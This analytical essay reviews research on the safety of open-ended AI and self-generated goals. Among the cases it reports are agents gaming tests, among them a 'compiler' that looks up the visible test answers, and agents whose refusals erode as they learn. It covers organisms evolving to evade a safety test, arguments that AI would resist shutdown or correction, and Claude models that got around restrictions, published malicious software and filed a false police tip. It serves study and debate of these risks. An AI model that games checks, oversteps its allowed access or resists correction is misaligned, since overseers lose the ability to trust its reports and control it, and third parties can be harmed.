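*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between creativity and control in open-ended systems. It imagines two societies that want to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and restricts what they share. The first society may also discover better weapons and spread the knowledge to everyone. The second avoids some of that danger, but its restrictions could prevent the invention it wants. Ecoffet and colleagues consider it unclear how to get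 the most benefit from open-ended systems at the least risk, and they offer few confident recommendations.

### Mismatched goals

In an open-ended search, what the experimenter wants, what the algorithm rewards and what the resulting agents try to do can differ in two ways.

In *specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, a system earns its reward without doing what the designer meant. Ecoffet and colleagues give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded for collecting dirt, that punctures its bag and collects the same dirt forever. In *goal misgeneralisation*, an agent learns a goal that fits the reward during training, then pursues it in situations where it no longer does. Hunger, for instance, helped people's ancestors survive and reproduce, but now leads many people to eat more than is good for them.

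Both problems can occur in systems that aren't open-ended, such as the vacuum cleaner, which has a single fixed task. But specification gaming is harder to avoid in an open-ended search because the reward is only indirectly related to what the designer wants. An engineer who wants an accurate image classifier can reward accuracy, but someone who hopes that an open-ended search will produce general AI has to guess which incentives might lead there. Biological evolution, for example, produced human intelligence by favouring survival and reproduction, a criterion that doesn't include intelligence.

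Ecoffet and colleagues add that a mismatch can be welcome, because love, justice and creativity would mostly disappear if people devoted themselves entirely to reproducing. In this analogy, however, the builders of an AI are in evolution's position, and the AI could defeat their criterion just as people who use birth control defeat evolution's.

### What follows from novelty

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that open-ended systems are inherently unpredictable. They derive this from the novelty condition in Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, which requires that every product eventually be followed by one that is harder to predict.

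Suppose a system designs new materials, and a safety inspector studies the first three designs and then stops. The inspector's loss for a later design is −ln p, where p is the probability the inspector assigned to it. If the expected loss is T − t, as in the earlier example of the student and the laboratory, it is 1 for the fourth design, 2 for the fifth and 3 for the sixth. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 37%, 14% and 5%. An inspector who approved the system after three designs would be less and less able to predict what it produced.

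The argument by Sheth and colleagues works if unpredictability means expected loss, but they state the result in terms of average probabilities, which doesn't quite follow. A design that always gets a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. One that gets 0.9 half the time and 0.2 the other half has a higher average loss, 0.86, but also a higher average probability, 0.55.

It also applies only to an inspector who has stopped studying new designs. One who studies each design before the next arrives has an expected loss of 1 every time, however long the system runs. The definition doesn't guarantee this, because a loss of T² − t also satisfies both conditions, and this inspector's loss would then grow at every step. But the learnability condition guarantees that seeing more of the earlier designs improves the prediction of any given later one. The definition therefore gives inspectors reason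 to keep studying new designs and not to rely on old forecasts.

Products that are hard to predict aren't necessarily harmful. A program could compose increasingly strange melodies without endangering anyone. Someone inspecting newly designed materials might care only whether they are toxic, which could stay easy to predict even as the designs became more surprising in other ways. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone don't imply a failure of alignment, which also depends on what people value.

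### When a passed test goes out of date

If a system changes after a safety test, the result may no longer apply to it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents became less safe as they learned from experience.

In one experiment, a coding agent worked on software problems for three rounds and wrote notes summarising the strategies it had used. The researchers then sent it requests for harmful code, with and without these notes in its prompt. The notes reduced its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4%, although the model's weights had not changed. The researchers suggest that agents rely too heavily on past experience. The comparison doesn't show whether the content of the notes weakened the refusals or a long list of other coding advice would have done the same.

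Retraining also made models less safe. Shao and colleagues tested models from Absolute Zero, which learn by setting and solving their own programming puzzles, and all of them gave fewer safe answers after this training. When they repeated the training for two models and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. Models can become less safe even when their self-generated training data contain nothing explicitly harmful.

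The decline can also be sudden. In a customer service simulation, an agent stored its past conversations and the ratings it received. The researchers gave it ten test questions after every ten conversations. Its answers stayed about equally safe until the test after conversation 60, when they became much less safe. Since the previous test, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings. The safety result from conversation 50 was therefore out of date within ten conversations.

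In more than 60% of cases, leading models chose actions that had earned high ratings but harmed users or the business. The researchers had written the models' memories by hand to encourage this, so the figure doesn't measure a decline in safety through experience. Agents also created or reused software tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, but the study has no earlier measurement to compare this with, so this figure doesn't measure a decline either.

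Sheth and colleagues cite a report of an agent that changed its own instructions. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software for personal AI assistants, and scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its configuration file. According to the report, nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

### Safe parts that combine badly

Testing the parts of a system separately can miss problems that arise when they work together. In another of Shao and colleagues' experiments, a program reorganised the steps a model used to solve coding problems, keeping arrangements that raised the model's score. In the highest-scoring arrangement, the model wrote three answers independently, and a final step chose or combined them. This arrangement looked harmless, but the share of harmful requests refused fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. In one case the researchers examined, the final step selected the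 most detailed answer, which was also the most harmful.

This can happen if the last step ignores refusals whenever it has another answer, because the system then refuses only when all three answers are refusals. If each answer independently has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, the chance that all three are is 0.363³, or 4.8%. This is close to the measured 5.6%, but the match may be partly luck, since three answers from the same model are unlikely to be fully independent. Under the same assumptions, a refusal rate of 90% would fall to 73%.

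A part that is safe for one use can also be unsafe for another. One agent wrote a tool that removed names, telephone numbers and similar details from customer records, and later used it on medical records. The tool left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

Hughes and colleagues raise the more speculative possibility that two open-ended systems could interact in a way that leaves neither open-ended. People who relied on those systems to solve new problems would then lose that ability, even though each system had worked well alone. Hughes and colleagues give no example.

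### When people rely on tests they can't look behind

People can guide an open-ended system only if they at least partly understand what it produces. Hughes and colleagues point out that even then, the system may lack a clear objective for people to adjust. For example, a system exploring all of mathematics might focus on obscure theorems, and its users would need a way to redirect it while keeping it open-ended.

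Coding agents can already write more code than programmers have time to review, so programmers have to rely on automated tests. An agent can learn to pass those tests without producing a program that works. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) measured this in *SpecBench*, a set of 30 programming tasks that range from a reader for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, and hidden tests checked whether the features worked together as the written specification required.

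Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests but often scored much lower on the hidden ones. With the coding assistant Claude Code, the gap was about 43 to 48 percentage points under each of three search methods. For the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by roughly 27 points with each tenfold increase in program size. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

*SpecBench* counts the whole gap as reward hacking, a broad use of the term. An agent that fails to make a database's features work together may have tried honestly and made mistakes. Weaker models had larger gaps, which is consistent with lack of skill being part of the cause. Another case was clearly exploitation, because an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just looked up the answers to the visible tests.

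*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, presented at a 2026 ICLR workshop, studied agents that repeatedly tried to improve a program, across thousands of attempts by three models in five agent configurations. The agents could see one set of evaluations but not a second, more realistic set. Visible scores rose without any real improvement in 73.8% of attempts to speed up code for graphics chips and 46.8% of attempts on algorithm problems. The share of reward hacking rose from 26.4% after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% after 100. This measure also includes programs that merely overfitted the visible evaluations.

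Having agents criticise their own work reduced the hacking rate on GPU code by 17 to 19 points in some configurations, but it gave no consistent benefit on the algorithm problems and made some results worse.

Agents don't always become more prone to reward hacking as they change. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), one research agent repeatedly rewrote the code of another. Over eight days, the system kept seven of 99 proposed rewrites. To be kept, a rewrite had to improve results on data that the rewritten agent never saw. On a separate family of tasks, reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for an agent that people had developed over two years.

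Hidden data may have caused the drop, because rewrites that only raised visible scores would have been unlikely to be kept, but the researchers did not isolate the cause. The two studies also measured different things, since agents in the workshop study kept revising a single program, whereas here the agent itself changed. Together, the results suggest that the danger depends heavily on how people select the changes to keep.

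### Is there a three-way trade-off?

Sheth and colleagues claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle". Speed is how fast a system produces things, novelty is how original they are, and safety means avoiding harm and respecting limits. They argue that the nature of open-ended exploration makes it impossible to improve any two without making the third worse.

Making an open-ended system safer doesn't always require making it slower or its output less original. Suppose a system produces 100 designs a day, and ten are dangerous for the same easily detected reason. An engineer who fixes that fault can make the system safer without reducing its speed or the originality of its designs. A trade-off appears only when no such improvements remain, and it might never matter for harmless products such as melodies.

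The claim is more convincing when time for safety checks is limited. Suppose reviewers work eight hours a day and need one hour to check an unfamiliar design or half an hour to check a variation on a familiar one. They can check eight unfamiliar designs or 16 variations a day. If the system produces 16 unfamiliar designs a day, they have to slow it down, ask for less originality or let half of the designs through unchecked. More reviewers or better tools would relax the limit, so the trade-off comes from limited reviewing capacity rather than from open-endedness itself.

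Sheth and colleagues' main example is OpenClaw, which reportedly had more than 300,000 users within 60 days of its launch, by which time its public collection of add-on skills had grown to over 5,400. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in that collection. This shows that an AI product can grow faster than its security improves, but without a slower-growing system for comparison, we can't tell whether the speed caused the vulnerabilities or whether they were avoidable.

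Sheth and colleagues reasonably conclude from the triangle that designers should decide openly how much risk to accept in each application. A system that invents games can explore more freely than one that designs drugs.

### Proposed remedies

Developers can keep a system in a contained world, such as a simulation or an isolated computer, while they study it. This limits direct harm as long as the containment holds. The island agents, for example, needed tighter confinement after the early runs. Containment also offers little protection against dangerous information once someone copies it out of the simulation.

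Agents that are safe in a simulation may fail outside it. Ecoffet and colleagues expect many of the near-term risks to come from moving agents out of simulation. They suggest a test that needs few resources, using POET, the algorithm that creates obstacle courses for simulated walkers. Researchers could change some of the physical constants, or rebuild the courses in a more realistic simulator, and see how well the walkers perform.

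A second remedy is to limit what a system may explore. Sheth and colleagues suggest keeping it within a small distance ε of a set of behaviours known to be safe. But if every new behaviour that passes a check joins the safe set, ten steps can take the system up to 10ε from where it began. If the set never grows, the system soon runs out of new things to try. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a benchmark for this problem, in which a search algorithm has to find as many new ways of moving as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. Both groups present these as research ideas and report no tests of them.

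There is better evidence for repeated evaluation. In the customer-service experiment, testing after every ten conversations revealed the sudden decline, although only after it had happened. The experiment with the self-rewriting research agent suggests that evaluations work better if the agent can't see them. But once versions are selected by a hidden score, the search can start to fit that score too. Srikanth and colleagues therefore also tested their agents on four benchmarks that were not used for selection.

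Shao and colleagues tried simple repairs on the two coding systems whose refusals had fallen. They told the first to treat its notes as references rather than rules, and the second to consider safety when choosing or combining answers.

| System | Result | Before the change | After the change | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with notes from experience | Refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
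| | Produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Reorganised steps | Refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| | Produced harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

Each repair restored only about a quarter of the lost refusals. Extra safety training for one of the Absolute Zero models had a smaller effect. It raised the model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

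People can also guide a search by choosing which products are interesting enough to develop further. Ecoffet and colleagues find animal breeding somewhat encouraging, since people bred friendly dogs from wolves, and breeders tamed foxes in only 30 generations. But people also released cane toads in Australia to solve one problem, and the toads damaged the ecosystem without solving it. Breeders can see a fox's behaviour and select for it, whereas nobody could observe all the effects of releasing the toads. This suggests that human guidance will work best against harms that people can recognise when they choose what to develop.

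Experiments have combined human choices with novelty search and made the search more efficient, but Ecoffet and colleagues consider it an open question whether this also makes the products safer. Human judgement is also slow and expensive. A model trained to predict people's choices could make far more choices than people can, but Sheth and colleagues warn that what it rates as interesting may not match people's values. Hughes and colleagues add that the system would have to alert people to unexpected and possibly important products, since people can't guide what they never see.

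Ecoffet and colleagues also propose measuring how predictable a search is. Researchers would run it for a while, copy it, and let the copies continue with different random choices. If the copies produced similar things, a few trial runs could help forecast the next run. The island agents diverged in a similar way, but this is little evidence about safety, since drawing butterflies and building towers are about equally harmless.

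Open-ended search can also be useful for safety. Researchers have used it to generate varied attacks on language models, which helps developers find weaknesses. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge this benefit and suggest building overseers that keep adapting along with the system they watch. Such an overseer would also change after its safety tests, so developers would have to keep testing it too.

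### Ordinary models change too

One reply to these concerns is that ordinary AI systems also surprise their developers, who retrain them. Users give them new kinds of tasks, and many now have memories that grow with use. Sheth and colleagues concede that AI systems lie on a continuum from static to fully open-ended, and that several of the risks occur in milder forms in partly adaptive systems.

The experiments mostly support this reply. The coding agents had assigned tasks and fixed scores, and the customer-service agent had an ordinary job. Their failures show that learning and optimisation can make a system less safe or its test scores less reliable. None of these studies compared an open-ended system with a similar system that wasn't open-ended, so they can't show how much open-endedness adds to these problems.

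In theory, open-ended systems differ more sharply from fixed models. If a model never changes and people keep giving it the same kinds of request, its answers next year will resemble today's, so a large enough test now will remain informative. An open-ended system has to keep producing things that are increasingly hard to predict from today's evidence, although the formal definition allows the increases in difficulty to shrink towards zero. Real systems also stop being open-ended at some point, as AdA did after about a month.

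For someone responsible for safety, how much a system can change between tests may matter more than how inventive it is. The customer-service agent wasn't very inventive, but it became unsafe within ten conversations. A much more inventive system could be easier to supervise if it changed slowly and its developers tested every new version before using it.

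## What self-generated goals change in the argument for catastrophe

The best-known argument that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe is about power. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, sums up a point he had been making for years: a robot built to play chess has a reason to stop anyone from turning it off, because it can't play chess when it is off. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, extended this reasoning to a wide range of goals. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, built it into an argument with six premises, which can be condensed to four:

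1. Advanced AI systems will plan towards goals.
2. Some of those goals will differ from what people intend.
3. Many goals give an AI reason to gain power and resist correction.
4. People will fail to correct this in time.

If all four are true, people could permanently lose control of their future. In 2021, Carlsmith put the probability of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

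The argument depends on every premise, so the effect of research on self-generated goals depends on which premises it bears on. Suppose someone gives the premises probabilities of 95%, 50%, 50% and 20%, each on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. The probability that all four hold is then 4.75%. Making the first premise certain raises this only to 5%, while doubling the probability of the last premise raises it to 9.5%.

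### Planning towards goals

Carlsmith is concerned with AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research and persuasion. These systems also plan using a model of the world accurate enough to represent what they could do with power over people. The argument is the same whether such a system chose its goals or a person assigned them, as with Omohundro's chess-playing robot.

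AI systems already work for long periods on goals they are assigned. In cybersecurity tests that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, Claude models spent 10 to 34 hours per run trying to retrieve a secret from a target computer.

The argument therefore doesn't depend on autotelic agents. But the research removes one objection to it, that nobody would build a machine with aims of its own. For more than twenty years, researchers have been trying to build machines that choose their own goals.

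It is less clear whether such machines will become common. Companies mostly pay for agents that do what customers ask, and few customers want an agent that might abandon its task to pursue a goal of its own. However, Carlsmith points out that people can have an incentive to build something with a property they don't want. For example, if the cheapest wood is flammable, furniture makers have a reason to sell flammable tables.

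Self-generated goals could spread in a similar way. Carlsmith suggests that the best way to automate many tasks may be to train general planners first, perhaps through something like evolution, and then adapt them to particular jobs. Absolute Zero already trains a model on puzzles the model sets itself, to improve its scores on problems set by people. If this became the cheapest way to train a capable assistant, developers would use it even if customers only ever assigned tasks. The finished assistant might or might not keep setting its own goals.

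### Goals that people did not intend

Autotelic agents make it harder to say what people intend. Engineers intend a robot arm to choose positions for a block, even though they don't foresee every position it will choose. Carlsmith makes a similar point about AlphaGo, whose designers intended it to play well without foreseeing its moves. He assumes that lying, stealing, harming people and resisting shutdown are generally unintended. But designers never considered many of the other possible goals. Carlsmith gives the example of a robot responding to an asteroid impact, where there may be no answer to what its designers intended. A larger goal space is likely to contain more such cases.

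AI systems can end up with the wrong goal even when people intend only one. Carlsmith recounts an evolutionary simulation by Ackley and Littman in which trees hid agents from predators. The agents evolved such a strong attraction to trees that, once past reproductive age, they starved to death rather than leave them. Engineers can at least compare an agent's behaviour with the intended goal when there is only one.

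Engineers can't check an open goal space one goal at a time. Suppose an agent can describe 1,000 simple goals and can also aim to achieve any two or three of them in a particular order. It can then choose from about a million pairs and a billion triples. An inspector who took one minute per goal and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about eight years to check the pairs and 8,300 years to check the triples.

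Checking a sample of the goals is quicker but can miss dangerous ones. If 1,000 goals drawn at random are all harmless, the inspector can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of all the goals are dangerous. An agent that then pursued 10,000 random goals might still pursue up to 30 dangerous ones. The real number could be higher, because agents don't usually choose goals at random. An agent that chooses them by learning progress keeps moving on to goals it could not achieve when the inspector took the sample.

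Checking each goal when the agent proposes it is more practical than checking all possible goals in advance, since most never come up. But if an agent proposes 10,000 goals, 1% of them are dangerous and the check catches 99% of those, one dangerous goal still gets through on average. The check also has to cover how the agent will pursue the goal. Omohundro argues that an agent could pursue even a harmless-sounding goal like "win at chess" in harmful ways.

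In *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, an earlier version of their position paper, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) define safety as the ability to identify, assess and reduce risks, even when a system's products are new. They argue that designers can't define it as the absence of listed errors if the system keeps producing things nobody has thought of. They add that a reward function normally helps people predict an agent's behaviour, and that open-ended systems lack one. This last claim is too strong, because most of the systems researchers have built have a selection criterion that people wrote. But a criterion such as learning progress lets people predict only that the agent will choose something it can get better at, which could be stacking blocks or breaking into email accounts.

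Self-generated goals therefore strengthen this premise mainly by making harmful goals harder to find in advance. There is little evidence that self-generated goals are worse than assigned ones, and most of those that researchers have recorded are harmless.

### Reasons to gain power

Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These goals include staying in operation, keeping its final goals unchanged, improving its abilities and acquiring resources. Omohundro's AGI-08 talk *The Basic AI Drives* (2009) predicts that a chess robot would try to copy itself onto other machines and steal resources unless its engineers designed it very carefully.

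Carlsmith treats this as a prediction that could be false. He imagines an AI that runs an electricity grid and wrongly sends power to only one of two towns. Taking over other computers might help it do this more effectively, but it might never consider such a plan, perhaps because its training discouraged that kind of thinking.

Another objection is that many people don't seem very interested in power. Carlsmith replies that this depends on how easy power is to get. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. He also cites an OpenAI experiment in which simulated agents trained to play hide-and-seek learned to seize movable blocks and ramps and lock them in place, although their reward depended only on who could see whom. The experiment shows that agents can learn to control resources as a means to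 another goal, though it shows this only in a very simple world.

Bostrom's argument that an agent would have reason to preserve itself assumes a goal that extends some way into the future, but most self-generated goals are short-lived. A robot arm's goal lasts for one attempt, and the island agents readily dropped theirs. Suppose an agent does one unit of useful work an hour, and could triple its speed by first spending five hours breaking into other computers. Doing so would increase its total work only if its goal lasted more than seven and a half hours.

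| What the agent plans for | Work done without breaking in | Work done if it breaks in first |
|---|---|---|
| One goal lasting 1 hour | 1 | 0 |
| One goal lasting 6 hours | 6 | 3 |
| One goal lasting 100 hours | 100 | 285 |
| Total learning from 100 goals of 1 hour each | 100 | 285 |

Breaking in benefits the agent only if it is planning more than seven and a half hours ahead, so a one-hour goal gives it no reason to break in. But Carlsmith warns that how short a goal must be to be safe depends on what an AI can do in that time. If the agent could break in within five minutes, it would benefit from doing so for any goal lasting more than seven and a half minutes.

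The last row of the table shows how a lasting selection criterion can cancel the protection that short goals give. None of the 100 goals justifies breaking in, but the agent's total learning does. Extra computing power, access to new places and continued operation would help with nearly any goal the agent might choose later, even if it doesn't yet know what those goals will be.

A criterion that rewards new experience may be especially hard to satisfy. A builder can finish a tower, but an agent that wants new experience always has a use for more. As it learns about a closed environment, it has less left to learn there and more reason to leave. This would not apply to an agent that has an almost endless number of things to learn where it is. The joystick robot, for example, could have kept learning new hand movements for a very long time.

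Whether the criterion leads to power-seeking depends on whether any part of the system plans to satisfy it. The joystick robot's formula only compares past results and ranks the objects. No part of the robot plans how to learn more next month, so the formula gives it no reason to protect its power supply.

A reinforcement learner trained on curiosity learns behaviour that brings future intrinsic rewards. Engineers can limit how far ahead it looks by lowering the discount factor γ, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.004% of an immediate one. With γ = 0.9999, it counts for about 90%. An agent rewarded for empowerment is a more direct concern, because influence is already its final goal.

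Nobody knows whether a lasting preference guides the choices of language-model agents with no written criterion. Evidence that agents left to themselves seek power is weak so far. Szeider's agents showed no sign of it. Some early island agents did read their world's source code, which went beyond the intended limits but wasn't necessarily an attempt to gain power.

Short-lived goals can also make an agent look easier to correct than it is. Bostrom's argument that agents will try to keep their goals unchanged covers only final goals, because an intelligent agent routinely revises its other goals. *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), also by Omohundro, predicts that a chess robot would resist a change that made it play checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. A curious robot might switch from blocks to a ball as soon as anyone asked, yet resist an engineer who tried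 to remove its curiosity. To find out whether it would resist, researchers would have to try changing the criterion it uses to choose goals.

### Correction in time

People may be able to correct many failures easily. In Carlsmith's example, a laboratory notices an AI trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. An AI that had copied itself onto an unknown number of computers would be much harder to remove.

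Carlsmith thinks dangerous new abilities are easier to prevent if the parts of a system that determine its behaviour, such as a network's weights, stay fixed. A new ability can turn a harmless motive into a harmful one. For example, someone who wants money can steal it once they learn to hack into bank accounts. Autotelic agents acquire new abilities by design, and their designers may not know which ones will come next.

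Corrections can also wear off, since further learning can weaken a model's safety training. If each update has a 1 in 500 chance of undoing a correction, the correction has about a 14% chance of surviving 1,000 updates.

Trying to correct a system can teach it to avoid detection. Carlsmith cites an experiment by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop simulated organisms from replicating too quickly. After each mutation, his program measured the organism's replication rate in a separate test environment and deleted the organism if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating during it. Ofria then varied the test conditions at random, and the organisms evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their replication, which let some of them pass.

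The program deleted the organisms it caught, so those it missed survived without any plan to deceive. The same thing could happen in any open-ended search that generates many variants and removes only those that fail a safety test.

Carlsmith expects weaker AI systems to misbehave in ways that people notice, which would give people time to respond. But he warns that noticeable misbehaviour may become rarer as systems get better at predicting what people will detect, even if no one has solved the underlying problem. A fix may also treat only the symptom. For example, penalising an AI for lying might teach it to tell only lies that people won't discover.

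One advantage of self-generated goals is that a designer who notices a problem and controls the criterion for selecting goals can redirect everything the agent does afterwards with a single change to that criterion.

Much of this premise is about human institutions. Carlsmith considers whether competition will push companies to take risks and whether the least careful of many developers will cause a disaster. Research on self-generated goals has almost no bearing on those questions.

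### The case that assigned tasks are the real danger

Someone who accepts the argument for catastrophe could still think that the main danger is AI systems pursuing assigned tasks too hard, and that self-generated goals are the wrong thing to worry about.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described four kinds of behaviour by Claude models. They had:

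- used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitted a sensitive form on a real website
- worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee
- used URL-shortening services to get past the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), most of the cases were what the company calls persistence, in which Claude, unable to finish a task as instructed, gets around the restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic thought clearer limits in the instructions might have prevented some of them.

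The cybersecurity tests from Anthropic's September assessment led to more serious failures. Claude Mythos 5 was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The model needed a phone number to register an email address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for one. It later published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a real company's database. Anthropic found no evidence of any goal beyond the assigned exercise. This strongly supports the view that an assigned task is enough, because the model sought money and access to finish it.

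Similar behaviour appears in less unusual settings. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Self*, tested 21 language-model agents in scenarios without malicious instructions and found that risky actions were common. In one example, an assistant that summarises hospital records sends them to an outside service to work faster. The rates of risky action depended strongly on how the researchers described the agent's character and whether they presented the situation as real, so these rates may not carry over to ordinary use.

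The most widely reported case from October fits this view less well. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". On a page about an unsolved murder, it filled in a police form, falsely claiming to have seen someone matching the description, though the page contained no description. The police system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it.

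A person had assigned the model the job of inventing tasks, but the model came up with this task itself. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. This is a small example of the problem with an open goal space, because whoever wrote the instructions had not anticipated the goal.

Some models have also acted against their instructions. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes case studies in which a model pursued a motivation of its own, such as protecting another model or steering a human coworker. The case studies don't measure how often this happens.

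Researchers could compare the two dangers by putting the same model in the same environment, with either an assigned task or a free choice of goals, and counting how often it gets around the same restrictions. If it does so mainly when it can't finish an assigned task, and rarely when it is free to drop a goal, that would support the view that assigned tasks are the main danger. If it does so just as often when it chooses its own goals, those goals need attention in their own right.

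### Building AI without agency

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues argue that the danger comes from agency itself, whoever chooses the goals. They propose a *Scientist AI* that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use the theories to answer questions. Both would track uncertainty instead of committing to a single explanation. People could use the system for research, or to block another AI's action if the estimated probability of harm was too high.

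A curious agent rewarded for information gain works out which observation would teach it the most and then goes to get it. The proposal separates these steps, so a Scientist AI could work out which experiment would be most informative and leave people to decide whether to run it.

If it works, the first premise would no longer apply to these systems, and neither would the other three, which depend on it. Carlsmith's paper, which predates the proposal, raises several difficulties. Predicting events or providing information may require an AI to plan what data to examine and what line of reasoning to follow, so training for better answers could unintentionally produce a planner. People could also combine parts that don't plan into a system that does, with one part suggesting business plans, another predicting their earnings and a third dividing the best plan into tasks. And if people had to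 approve every step, competition would give companies a reason to remove the people.

The case for avoiding agency would be stronger if a non-agentic system made discoveries as well as the best agents did, and if researchers found no hidden planning in it as it became more capable. The case would be weaker if an AI had to choose and run its own experiments to understand the world well, or if users routinely connected the system to programs that acted on its answers.

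### Keeping curiosity in safe settings

A more moderate position is that developers can build curious agents as long as they limit where the agents explore, for example to games or other low-risk settings. Carlsmith discusses restricting an AI's options, such as by keeping it on a computer without internet access, but notes that these restrictions have to improve as the AI becomes more capable.

Anthropic's experience is evidence both for and against relying on containment. The company believes its cybersecurity incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. However, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the environment connected to the internet, so containment failed through human error before any AI had to defeat it.

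Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe as the four it already knew about. This suggests that such failures are rare, but we learn little from it about what a model will do when containment fails, because most models in those transcripts presumably had no way to escape. After the October findings, the company switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

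Even perfect containment protects people only while the agent stays inside. Carlsmith points out that having more influence on the world changes the agent's circumstances, and that a sophisticated agent might recognise the change.

Researchers could test this position by building one sealed environment inside another. They would train some agents with a lasting reward for new experience and others without it until both groups had little left to learn in the inner environment, then leave open an exit that the agents had been told not to use. If both groups stayed inside, the case for safe settings would be stronger. If the curious agents left more often as they ran out of things to learn, containment would be most likely to fail after seeming to work for a long time.
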